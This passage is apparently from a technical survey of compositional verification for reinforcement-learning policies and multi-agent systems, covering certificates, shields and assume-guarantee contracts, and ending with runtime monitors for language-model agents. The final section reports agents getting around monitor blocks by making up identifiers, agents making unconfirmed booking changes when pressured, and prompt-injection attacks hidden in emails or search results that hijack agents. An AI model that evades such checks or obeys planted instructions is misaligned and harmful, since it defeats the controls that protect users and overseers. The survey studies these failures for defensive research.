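The verifier divided the entry region for each of the four kinds of turn into 1,000 pieces, which took between 6 and 12 hours each on average, and some took more than 60. The total was about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each piece occupied one core. Much of this time was due to the timing of the handover. The controller acts ten times a second, and the car travels 24 cm between decisions, so it can't switch exactly at the boundary. Without this complication, 20 pieces per turn were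 enough, at 2 to 3 hours each.

The proof applies to a known, deterministic model with constant throttle. The simulated car uses only 21 laser rays instead of the real sensor's 1,081, because verification gets exponentially harder as rays are added. Splitting the task also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of several sizes to drive a whole track, and none completed a lap.

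### Dividing up the permitted failures

Few learned policies succeed every time, so somebody has to decide how often each one may fail. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to automate this decision. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to policies that see only images of their immediate surroundings.

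The designer gives each subtask an entry set, an exit set and a time limit. Each exit set must lie entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set. The same subtasks are then available wherever in the exit set a policy stops, so a planner can treat the whole exit set as one state. The planning model is a small parametric MDP in which each subtask has an unknown probability p of leading to its exit set and otherwise leads to failure. Neary and colleagues proved that if every policy achieves its p from every state in its entry set, the real system reaches the goal at least as often as the planning model predicts.

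An optimisation program then looks for the smallest values of p that still allow some route to reach the overall target. Subtasks that the route doesn't use get a target of zero, so they need no training. The system trains the policy furthest below its target, measures its success rate and solves the problem again. Once a policy has used up its training budget, its measured rate becomes an upper limit on its target, and the program has to find a plan within that limit.

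The main test was a labyrinth with 12 possible subtasks, each taking the agent through part of it. Some rooms contain lava, which ends the run, and each action has a 10% chance of going wrong. The target was an overall success rate of 0.95. The program first chose the shortest route, through the lava rooms, which required a success rate of 0.97 in the upper lava room. After 500,000 training steps, the policy for that room reached only 0.88. The program then switched to a longer route around the lava, with five subtasks and a target of 0.99 for each, and met the overall target.

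Training the compositional system took fewer than 2 million steps in total, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair because the single policy had no information about entry and exit sets. In a version with continuous motion, a single policy had not met the target after more than 13 million steps, while the compositional system needed 450,000.

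They also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and solved them in order. The first required three new policies, the second required one, and the third required two. Before the agent had taken any steps in the fourth, the planning model correctly predicted that existing policies would meet the 0.95 target.

However, these predictions rest on estimates. The theorem requires a bound for the worst state in each entry set, but Neary and colleagues ran each policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states, which measures an average. The number of runs is also rather low. If all 300 succeed, we can be 95% confident that the policy's average success rate is at least 99%, but the same confidence for five subtasks at once would require about 460 successful runs of each. In practice, the predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their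 worst-case estimates are rough, particularly in the continuous version, where each entry set contains infinitely many states.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) divides a risk budget among policies differently. In one example, a drone can reach its destination through either of two rooms, with a separate policy for each leg. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% risk that the drone comes closer to an obstacle than some distance d, and wants d to be as large as possible. The algorithm might allow a 4% risk on the first leg and 1% on the second. It then finds the distance that the first policy keeps in 96% of its runs and the distance that the second keeps in 99%, and takes the smaller as the result for this split. It compares splits and routes and returns the best.

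The risks on the legs can't add up to more than 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. Shabadi and Alur assume independence only to prove that the result is close to the best possible when there are enough samples and the algorithm divides the budget finely enough. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so the algorithm avoids checking them all by storing only the best route so far to each point for each amount of risk used.

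One approach is to test each policy from the states where the previous policies on the route actually ended. This would have exposed the problem with the door frame, and it doesn't require a bound for every state in an entry set. But the measurements apply only to that chain of policies. If someone retrains the first policy, they need new samples for all the later ones.

### Multiplying certificates

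When engineers have a model of the random disturbances, they can use a certificate to prove a bound that holds for every entry state. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) joins such certificates. The user writes the task in SpectRL, a language for specifying regions to reach, in sequence or as alternatives, while avoiding others. A program turns the specification into a graph whose points are regions and whose links are subtasks. For each link, it trains a policy and a certificate together and searches for the highest success probability it can prove.

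Each link ends in the region where the next begins, and each certificate covers every state in its starting region, so the next certificate always applies where the previous link ends. A route's probability is the product of its links' probabilities. The program works forwards through the graph, keeps the best result for each region, and stops at any region whose probability is below the overall target.

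Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound for a single certificate, which matters more as chains get longer. The older bound uses only the ratio of the danger level at the start to the level in the unsafe states. The newer bound also uses the number of steps. If each step can raise the level by only a limited amount, an unsafe run needs some minimum number of steps, and the expected level shrinks at each one. In the earlier corridor example, the expected level falls by a factor of 0.8 per step, and the robot needs at least four steps to reach the hole. The bound on its chance of falling in therefore drops from 1/16 to 0.8^4/16, or from about 6.3% to 2.6%.

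The test used a simulated building with nine rooms, in which random noise disturbs every step. The program could not certify any single policy for the whole task, but it certified a route with three links, with proved success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplied together, these give only 33% for the whole route. Proving 95% for the route would require about 98.3% for each link.

The true success rate is probably much higher than 33%, since none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted hit a wall. But the bounds for the links are multiplied together, so any underestimates compound. If each link really succeeded 99% of the time and the program could prove only 70%, the proved rate for three links would be 34%, while the true rate would be 97%. The example is also small, with just two state variables, and each link had a four-hour time limit. The program could not verify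 the simplest route, through the bottom right room, so its ability to try other routes was useful.

### When real entries differ from training starts

Often people have a simulator but no model of the dynamics. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues learn a small model of each room along with the policies for leaving it. A neural network maps each detailed state to one of finitely many abstract states, and the policy chooses actions based on the abstract state. A planning program then uses the learned models to choose an exit for each room, depending on which door the agent entered through.

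Delgrange and colleagues treat the mismatch between successive policies as a shift in the distribution of starting states. In their example, moving enemies can follow the agent between rooms. During training, the simulator places the enemies arbitrarily, but when the agent arrives from another room, their positions depend on what happened there. A model that is accurate for the starting states used in training may be wrong for the states in which the agent actually enters the room.

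They prove a bound on the damage. It holds only if the training starts cover every state in which the agent may enter the room in use. The bound grows with the largest ratio between a state's probability as an entry state in use and in training, raised to the power of the number of states. If one entry state is 10% more likely in use than in training, and the room has 100 states, the bound can multiply the model's error by almost 14,000.

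The bound was uninformative in their experiments even without this factor. They measure a model's error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, and the four learned models had errors between 0.48 and 0.78. The theorem multiplies the error by at least 100 at the discount factor they used, 0.99, so the bound on the difference between the predicted and real values is at least 48. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1.

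The table compares the planner's predictions with 30 test runs per training seed. The predictions are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate | Discounted value, predicted | Discounted value, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

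Only the first row gives some support for Delgrange and colleagues' claim that the observed values are close to the predicted ones. In the other rows, the prediction is at least 20 times too high. The approach did better as a training method. A standard algorithm never learned to reach the goal in nine rooms, whereas a system composed of just four policies, one for each direction, succeeded about half the time in 25 rooms. The published version of the work, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), includes case studies with visual inputs.

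### Repairing a bad handover

All of these methods start from regions that may be badly chosen. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that changes the regions when training fails. It takes a SpectRL task and looks for links whose policies succeed too rarely. It then tries four kinds of repair in turn:

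1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, or marks places where runs failed as unsafe.
2. It adds an intermediate region halfway along a difficult link.
3. It separates the starts that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the successful side as the entry region.
4. It looks for a detour through other regions in the graph.

AutoSpec's third repair would cut the positions against the door frame out of B's entry region, and A would then have to learn to end somewhere else. In a test where some starts could not lead to the goal, this repair raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. Removing a trap from a target region raised it from 15% to 85%, and adding an intermediate region raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, the repairs together raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, and the average computing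 time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run satisfying the repaired specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make a task easier by dropping part of it. They did not prove that the policies succeed. AutoSpec draws the new boundaries from a sample of runs, so bad starts may remain inside them. Each whole-task success rate is the product of rates measured separately for each link, over 1,000 runs. These products are accurate only if each link was tested from the starts that the previous policy produces.

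AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with an algorithm that divided training among all the links at once, several links had no successful runs, and AutoSpec could not repair them.

### Who divides the task?

The six approaches automate different parts of the work, but each needs a person to provide an initial division of the task.

| Work | What people supply | Dynamics | What the proofs cover | What comes from test runs |
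|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | kinds of track segment | known, deterministic | safety and progress on any track | only candidate regions |
| Neary and colleagues | entry and exit sets | simulator | the rule for combining subtasks | success rate of each subtask |
| Žikelić and colleagues | regions and possible links | known, random | success probability of each link and the whole route | nothing |
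| Delgrange and colleagues | rooms and exits | simulator | effect of model errors on predictions | model errors and entry states |
| Shabadi and Alur | graph of available policies | simulator | the rule for dividing the risk | risk of each policy |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | a rough specification | simulator | the repaired task implies the original | success rates and new boundaries |

Most of the experiments involve navigation, where doorways and bends are natural places to divide the task. AutoSpec also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to reach around an invisible wall, but there too the user had specified an intermediate region. It is less clear where to divide a task such as folding a shirt, in which the robot may never return to anything like a standard position.

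Both approaches that prove a bound for the whole system need a known model. The car model has four state variables and the building model has two. The other approaches can handle larger or unknown systems, but they rely on measured success rates or errors. In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues still described the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to deployment.

Entry sets should make it easier to change one policy later. In the nine-room building, engineers who retrain the policy for one link need a new certificate only for that link. But the racing car's guessing network sometimes selects the wrong controller, so a controller trained for sharp turns may briefly steer the car on another kind of segment. Engineers who retrain that controller may have to repeat the proofs for the other segments too.

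## What happens when several learned policies act at the same time?

Policies that run in sequence affect each other only at the handover. When they run at the same time, each one is part of the others' environment at every step, so a contract has to describe what the other policies do throughout the run. Learning makes this harder because the other policies may still be changing.

Suppose two warehouse robots often meet at a narrow crossing. Early in training, robot B always stops there, so robot A learns to drive through without slowing down, and in tests it never collides. Later B learns that stopping wastes time and starts driving through as well. A's policy has not changed, but it now causes collisions, because it was safe only while B stopped and nothing required B to keep stopping.

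When several agents learn at the same time, an agent that takes the same action in the same observed state can get different rewards and next states, because other agents have updated their policies (*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026). Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays fixed. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), non-stationarity invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

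Engineers can freeze all the policies after training, but a proof about policy A then covers only the frozen version of policy B. A contract instead specifies behaviour that B must maintain throughout training and after every update, and the proof about A relies on that behaviour. Engineers can train A against every neighbouring policy that would satisfy the contract, or force B to satisfy it.

### Training against the worst neighbour

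In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) train each agent against the worst neighbour behaviour that its contract allows. They model a network of components in which each component's next state depends on its own state and action and on its neighbours' current states. In a road network, for example, the queue at one traffic light depends on the queues at adjacent lights. Each component's specification is a finite automaton that tracks progress during the run.

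At every step, an agent must receive a label for each neighbour, by observation or communication, but it doesn't need the neighbours' exact states. In the traffic example, the label shows whether the neighbour's queue has fewer than 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or more than 20. The agent also knows the neighbours' specifications, so it can follow their progress, and it may have a coarse model of how their labels can change.

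The method computes a value for each component, which is a lower bound on its probability of success against the worst neighbour. With no steps left, the value is 1 if both the component and its neighbour have met their specifications, and 0 otherwise. The value with one more step left comes from a small game:

1. An imaginary opponent chooses the neighbour's current label from those that the neighbour's specification allows.
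2. The agent sees the label and chooses an action.
3. The opponent chooses the neighbour's exact state from all the states with that label.
4. Chance determines the component's next state, and the game continues from there with one step fewer.

The agent tries to make the expected value as high as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as low as possible.

Suppose a traffic light can always keep its queue within the limit when the neighbour's queue is short, but only with probability 0.99 per step when the neighbour's queue is medium. The opponent always chooses "medium", so the value for ten steps is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the probability that both components succeed is at least the product of their values. For two such lights, this lower bound is about 0.82.

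The proof is a probabilistic version of the induction over time that showed circular reasoning was sound for the copying components. Given the current states and actions, the two components' random outcomes are independent, so the expected values can be multiplied. Replacing each neighbour's state with the worst one cannot raise the product.

The bound can be far too low, because it assumes the worst neighbour at every step and for every component at once. It also works badly for tasks without a deadline. If the neighbour's specification and the coarse model both allow the neighbour to wait, the worst-case neighbour waits forever and the bound is zero.

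Kazemi and colleagues also state a second form of the bound, which appears to be too strong. It considers every fixed run of the neighbour that meets its specification, instead of an opponent that reacts. Suppose two components each toss a coin. At the next step, the first succeeds if the coins match and the second succeeds if they differ, so they can never both succeed. But against any fixed coin, each succeeds with probability 0.5, so the second form implies a joint probability of at least 0.25. The game gives the correct answer because its opponent chooses the neighbour's coin after seeing the component's own, which makes both values zero.

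### From exact values to simulated success rates

The theorem is about the game's exact values, but the agents have to estimate them from samples. Kazemi and colleagues use minimax-Q learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for the agent's and the opponent's choices. The estimates converge to the exact values if the learner tries every choice in every state infinitely often and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. After finite training, an estimate may still be too high, in which case the product is not a valid lower bound. For larger problems, Kazemi and colleagues replace the table with a neural network, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

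They therefore ran the trained policies together in simulation and counted successes in three case studies:

- **A 4×3 grid.** Two agents must swap places without colliding. Each learned to go around the other on its own side. Movement is deterministic, so a pair of policies either always succeeds or always fails.
- **Sixteen rooms in a circle.** Each room's heater must keep the temperature between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and bring it between 21 and 22 at some point. Heat flows between adjacent rooms.
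- **Nine intersections.** Each traffic light must keep its queue at no more than 20 cars for 100 steps.

Because all the rooms are alike, Kazemi and colleagues trained one policy in a network of three rooms and used it in all sixteen. Training took 10 minutes on a laptop, and the traffic policy took 100 minutes. For both tasks, they estimated the success rate from 1,000 simulated runs.

A simulated success rate measures how often these particular policies succeed together. It doesn't show whether a policy would succeed with every neighbour that meets the contract, which an engineer needs to know before retraining one of the neighbours. The exact game value would show this, but nobody has proved what it is for the rooms and intersections.

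### Forcing an agent to keep its promise

A shield enforces a safety property directly. It gives a set of permitted actions for each state, and an agent that always picks from this set never violates the property. A program computes the shield by pruning, much as with interface automata, except that it marks a state only if every action there might lead to a marked state. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. Computing it requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities.

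The guarantee comes from the shield, so it holds for every policy, including one that has just started training. Retraining only changes which of the permitted actions the agent prefers. In the warehouse, a shield could make robot B stop at the crossing from its first training step, so robot A could safely rely on B stopping.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) extended shields from one agent to several. Its central shield checks the joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes the actions of as few agents as possible. But a central shield needs information about all the agents at every step, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Separate shields would avoid both problems, but they can rule out good behaviour.

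Shielding each agent separately can rule out safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and must not both choose 1. Suppose the team gets the most reward when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. A central shield permits this pair and the two other safe pairs. If each agent has its own shield, which permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does, both shields must forbid 1. That leaves only (0, 0), so the team can no longer choose its best safe pair.

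Separate shields can't permit exactly the three safe pairs, because if each agent may choose 1 without knowing the other's choice, both may do so at once. They can only permit "rectangles", meaning every combination of one agent's permitted actions with the other's. The largest safe rectangles here contain two pairs, which requires one agent to promise always to choose 0 so that the other may choose freely. Choosing a contract therefore means deciding which agent makes this promise, and the best pair is available only if agent 2 does.

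Separate shields also work less well when agents can observe little. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build one machine that tracks the joint state, then derive a local shield for each agent from it. Each local shield keeps a list of the joint states consistent with what its agent has observed so far. This memory can help even agents that observe nothing, because the shields can follow a fixed plan for who moves when.

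Yang and Yoshida tested their shields on small grids with agents that chose at random among the permitted actions. On a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, two unshielded agents collided in 73% of runs. With shields and a view of one cell in each direction, they never collided. A cautious shield often made the agents stand still, and both reached their targets in only 5.5% of runs. A more permissive shield raised this to 91%. But in 41% of runs with three agents, the permissive shield had no action that it could guarantee was safe. Extending the view to two cells reduced this to 2%.

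### Promises in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) adapts the asymmetric assume-guarantee rule to shields. The method puts the agents in order, and each agent may rely only on the guarantees of those before it.

Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car speeds up and slows down at random, and an agent controls each of the other nine. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. It sees its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A crash brings both cars to an uncontrolled halt.

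A car in the middle can't have its own shield without assumptions, because the car behind might hit and halt it, leaving it unable to control the gap ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore build each car's shield on the assumption that the cars behind it meet their guarantees. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield prevents it from hitting the next car, which makes a shield for that car possible, and so on up the line.

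To compute an agent's shield, the method removes from the model all behaviour that would break the earlier promises. It then keeps only the variables the agent can see. An observation counts as safe only if every joint state that would look the same to the agent is safe. Otherwise, in the two-agent example, choosing 1 would seem safe to both agents, because it is safe for each if the other chooses 0.

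Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was only 3% complete. To make the computation feasible, they reduced the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50. The central shield then took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. At 200 metres, computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use it.

The difference comes from the number of states. If speeds take only even values between −10 and 20 metres per second, and gaps are whole metres, one agent has to distinguish about 51,000 safe situations, while the ten cars together have about 5 × 10^32.

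The second case study is a chemical plant with ten storage units that supply each other. No unit may overflow, and the two that serve customers may not run empty. One of those two can't get enough from its outside supplier to meet peak demand, so a shield for it exists only if the units that feed it are guaranteed not to run empty either. With that guarantee added for every unit, computing the shields took less than a second.

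In both examples, people chose the promises by hand. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art", though they think natural choices are common. The method also needs an order, so it can't handle two robots carrying a table together if each can keep its end level only as long as the other does.

### Training in order

Training agents in a suitable order can also keep an agent's observations from shifting as other agents learn. Brorholt and colleagues train each agent only after they have finished training all the agents that influence what it observes. They prove that the agent then sees the same distribution of observations in training as in the finished system.

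The cars are trained from front to back because each car's observations depend on the car ahead. This is the reverse of the order of promises, since each car's safety depends on promises from the cars behind it. This training order works because the shields prevent cars from being hit from behind. Otherwise, a car's observations would also depend on the cars behind it, and there would be no valid order.

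In the car example, the score was the total gap that the agents left over 100 seconds, and lower was better. Random driving behind the shields scored about 71,900 on average, and training in order lowered this to 26,400. A single policy that chose actions for all nine cars was hardly better than random. MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm that ran without shields, had a best score of 16,900, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing. In the chemical plant, where lower was also better, training in order scored 172 and MAPPO scored 291.

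Each agent optimises only its own objective, so the result may not be best for the team. If engineers retrain the front agent, the policies behind it may perform worse because they learned to follow a car that drove differently. But they remain safe, because their shields do not depend on how the car ahead was trained.

### Promises that depend on each other

Adalat and colleagues drop the order. Their contract contains one promise for each agent, written in temporal logic, and each agent may rely on the promises of all the others. A program certifies the whole contract at once:

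1. It checks that the promises together imply the safety property for the team.
2. It builds a model that combines the joint state of the environment with an automaton for each promise.
3. It removes every state in which some agent has broken its promise.
4. It removes every state that offers no rectangle of actions guaranteed to lead only to remaining states, and repeats this until nothing changes.

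If the initial state survives, the contract is certified, and each agent's shield permits the actions on its side of the rectangle. Induction over time shows that the team stays within the surviving states. The agents don't need to communicate while they run, but each must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

In one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, its shield must keep it away from the doors, because a holder might step off a plate. Under the contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. This particular contract would probably also fit Brorholt and colleagues' order, since a holder can stay on its plate whatever the runner does.

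Adalat and colleagues also search for promises automatically by trying many combinations of short formulas. The table shows how many they considered and certified, and whether ordinary separate shields can enforce the team's safety property.

| Environment | Candidate contracts | Certified | Ordinary separate shields exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connecting routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | no |
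| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Pressure plates | 2 | 1 | no |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | no |

During training, a program tries the certified contracts and increasingly favours those under which the team has recently earned the most. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the team is safe throughout training. If some certified contract permits the best safe policy, the team can in principle learn that policy, but Adalat and colleagues don't prove that it will. In the three environments where ordinary shields exist, teams using the contracts earned more reward than teams using those shields, and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team.

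To certify a contract that passes the first check, the program still builds the joint state space. The line of cars in these tests has only two agents, with top speeds of 2 and gaps below 20, which gives fewer than 3,000 safe joint states before adding the automata. Adalat and colleagues report that the contracts add little to training time, but that comparison leaves out certification time.

### Why shields have trouble with probabilities

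The certified contracts cover only deterministic safety, which means that no possible run may violate the property. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

Even for one agent, shields are harder to define when some risk is acceptable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shield can't keep both classical guarantees, which are that the agent is always safe and that the shield forbids no more than necessary. The paper offers some shields with weaker guarantees and others that keep the strong safety guarantee.

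Suppose a robot is allowed to crash in at most 5% of runs, and its route has two optional shortcuts, each with a 4% risk of a crash. Taking either one alone is acceptable, but taking both raises the risk to almost 8%. A shield that checks each shortcut separately must either forbid an acceptable choice or let the total risk exceed the limit. With several agents, the contract would also have to divide the permitted risk among them, and no agent could tell from its own actions how much the others had already used.

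### One subtask at a time

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts with success probabilities for teams of agents with different abilities. In the running example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze as they would on a chessboard. They have to press plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

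An automaton describes the possible orders of events, such as "someone presses the blue plate". A program splits it into smaller automata, one for each event. Each tracks whether its event may be needed later, is possible now, or can no longer be needed. A contract covers one or more events and specifies, for each, a time limit, a required probability of success and how to choose the next event. The contract does not name an agent, so any agent that meets the requirements can take it on.

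Success probabilities can be combined here because the team works on only one event at a time, while all other agents stay idle. Klukas and Neary assume that idle agents don't interfere with the active one. In the maze, several agents can share a square, so an idle agent never blocks another, and it can hold down a plate by staying on it. With these restrictions, the parallel problem becomes a sequence of subtasks with entry sets, and the parametric-MDP method for dividing up permitted failures applies again. Klukas and Neary extend it to choose which agent does which job.

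In the maze, the program first assigned the king to a plate that only the knight could reach at that point. After about 940,000 training steps, the king's estimated success rate was 1% for reaching the plate and 55% for reaching the throne. The program switched to another route and reassigned several jobs. By 2.75 million steps, every job on the new route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%.

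Klukas and Neary also compared their method with three others on cooperative gridworlds, two with buttons to press and one in which two cooks make soup. Their teams succeeded in all 50 final tests for each of five training seeds, which gives 95% confidence that a given team succeeds at least 94% of the time.

The other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train as Klukas and Neary's, but these figures come from short timing runs and don't measure the time needed to reach a given success rate. Klukas and Neary's policies are tables, while the other methods train neural networks, and the methods also count training steps differently. As Klukas and Neary note, the timings can't separate the effect of their contracts from the effect of the learning algorithm. Their teams sometimes needed more steps to finish a task, because agents that could have worked at the same time had to take turns.

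The contracts require a minimum success probability from every state in the entry set, but the program, like Neary and colleagues' earlier experiments, measured only an average, in this case over 128 runs. Klukas and Neary write that these estimates are not certified lower bounds.

### Does verification become cheaper?

Another way to make verification easier is to simplify the policies. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces neural policies with decision trees that imitate them, then uses the model checker PRISM to check the agents in pairs. Ten agents need 45 such checks. The trees match the networks with 97.9% fidelity. If this means that each decision has an independent 2.1% chance of differing, a tree and its network agree on 50 decisions in a row only about 35% of the time. The results therefore apply to the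 trees, and engineers who want to rely on them should deploy the trees instead of the networks. Checking pairs can also miss problems that arise only when a third agent changes how two others behave.

The table compares the approaches.

| Work | What it combines | What agents share or engineers model jointly | Is verification cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | values of local games | neighbours' labels at every step | the games are smaller, but exact values are proved only for tables, in the limit |
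| Yang and Yoshida | local shields | joint states, when building the shields | no |
| Brorholt and colleagues | local shields, in order | promises agreed in advance | yes, 3 seconds instead of 78 minutes |
| Adalat and colleagues | local shields, all at once | joint states, when certifying the contract | no |
| Klukas and Neary | policies for single events | progress of the task; idle agents must not interfere | the subtasks are smaller, but their success rates are only estimates |
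| *Decision Tree Distillation* | checks of pairs of agents | the states of each pair | yes, for the trees |

Brorholt and colleagues give the clearest evidence that compositional verification reduces computation, because they measured how much the proof itself needed. The reduction depends on agents that need to see only a few variables and on guarantees that can be put in order.

Circular promises don't always require a joint model. Kazemi and colleagues' bound is also circular, but the program can compute each value from one component and its neighbours' labels. Because the bound allows for any neighbour that meets its contract, it can reject behaviour that would be safe with the actual team. Adalat and colleagues' joint model shows exactly which combinations of actions are safe under a contract, so it can permit more of them, but it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

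## Can contracts be applied to language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Developers first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the tool calls in its output, such as running code or issuing a refund, and adds the results to the text.

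An entry set for such a policy would be a set of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. A proof is therefore feasible only if the set has a compact formal description, which "every reasonable request for a refund" does not. Messages between agents cause a similar problem because the classical rules need events with fixed meanings, and "looks good to me" could be an approval or just politeness.

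*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to one prompt has some property. The verifier explores possible responses token by token and adds up their probabilities. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.7 and the unacceptable ones 0.05, the true probability of an acceptable response is between 0.7 and 0.95, and further search narrows the range. This worked for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. But a differently worded prompt needs a new computation, and no current verifier bounds such a model's behaviour over a useful set of prompts.

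### Contracts on tool calls

Most researchers therefore write contracts about the tool calls, which have a fixed format. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic. For a customer service agent, the guarantee might be that approval comes before any refund and that no refund exceeds $42, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The paper's tool, ContrAgent, turns both into monitors. If the model proposes a $50 refund, the tool blocks the call and sends the model an explanation.

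The table shows average results for seven kinds of customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Software enforces the rules whatever the model does, but task completion depends on the model and can only be measured.

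The same is true of most liveness properties. ContrAgent can stop a forbidden refund, but it can't make the model send a confirmation after a permitted one. It can only remind the model and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

A monitor also misses harm that its contracts can't describe. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attempts to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in emails or search results. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed the agent's written answer.

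Another option is to withhold tools until the model is allowed to use them. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this on an airline agent that must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. Simulated customers pressured the agent with messages like "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent with the rule in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent had no access to the booking tools until the customer's latest message contained "yes" or a close variant. It made no unconfirmed changes and completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

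The count of zero violations follows from the design, because the same keyword test unlocks the tools and defines a violation. A customer who replied "Yes, but not that one" would pass the test. The software guarantees that the customer wrote a certain word, but determining whether they agreed to this particular change still requires interpreting their reply.

Concordat also checks a simple form of refinement. A developer can add steps to an existing agent, but the library rejects the extension if hiding the new steps leaves a sequence that the original did not allow. For example, an extended refund agent can't skip the approval. Unlike alternating refinement, this check lets the new agent drop choices that the original offered.

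Someone still has to write the formal rules, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another experiment the review describes, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they got around the blocks, for instance by making up identifiers. This is much worse than ContrAgent's result, though the two experiments used different tasks. The review gives both the translation and monitoring findings its lowest certainty rating because each rests on a single study.

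### Proofs about the harness

The harness is ordinary software, so the usual verification methods can prove properties of it. *Agentproof* (2026) checks the graph of an agent's workflow before deployment and can find, for example, a path that reaches a payment step without approval. *λ_A* (2026) defines a typed language for combining agents and includes computer-checked proofs. *Agent Contracts* (2026) limits time and resources, and its rules keep delegated budgets within the original total.

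*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds a computer-checked guarantee about information flow. Roughly, secret data can't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees unless the program deliberately reclassifies that data. Secret data may still affect whether the program finishes.

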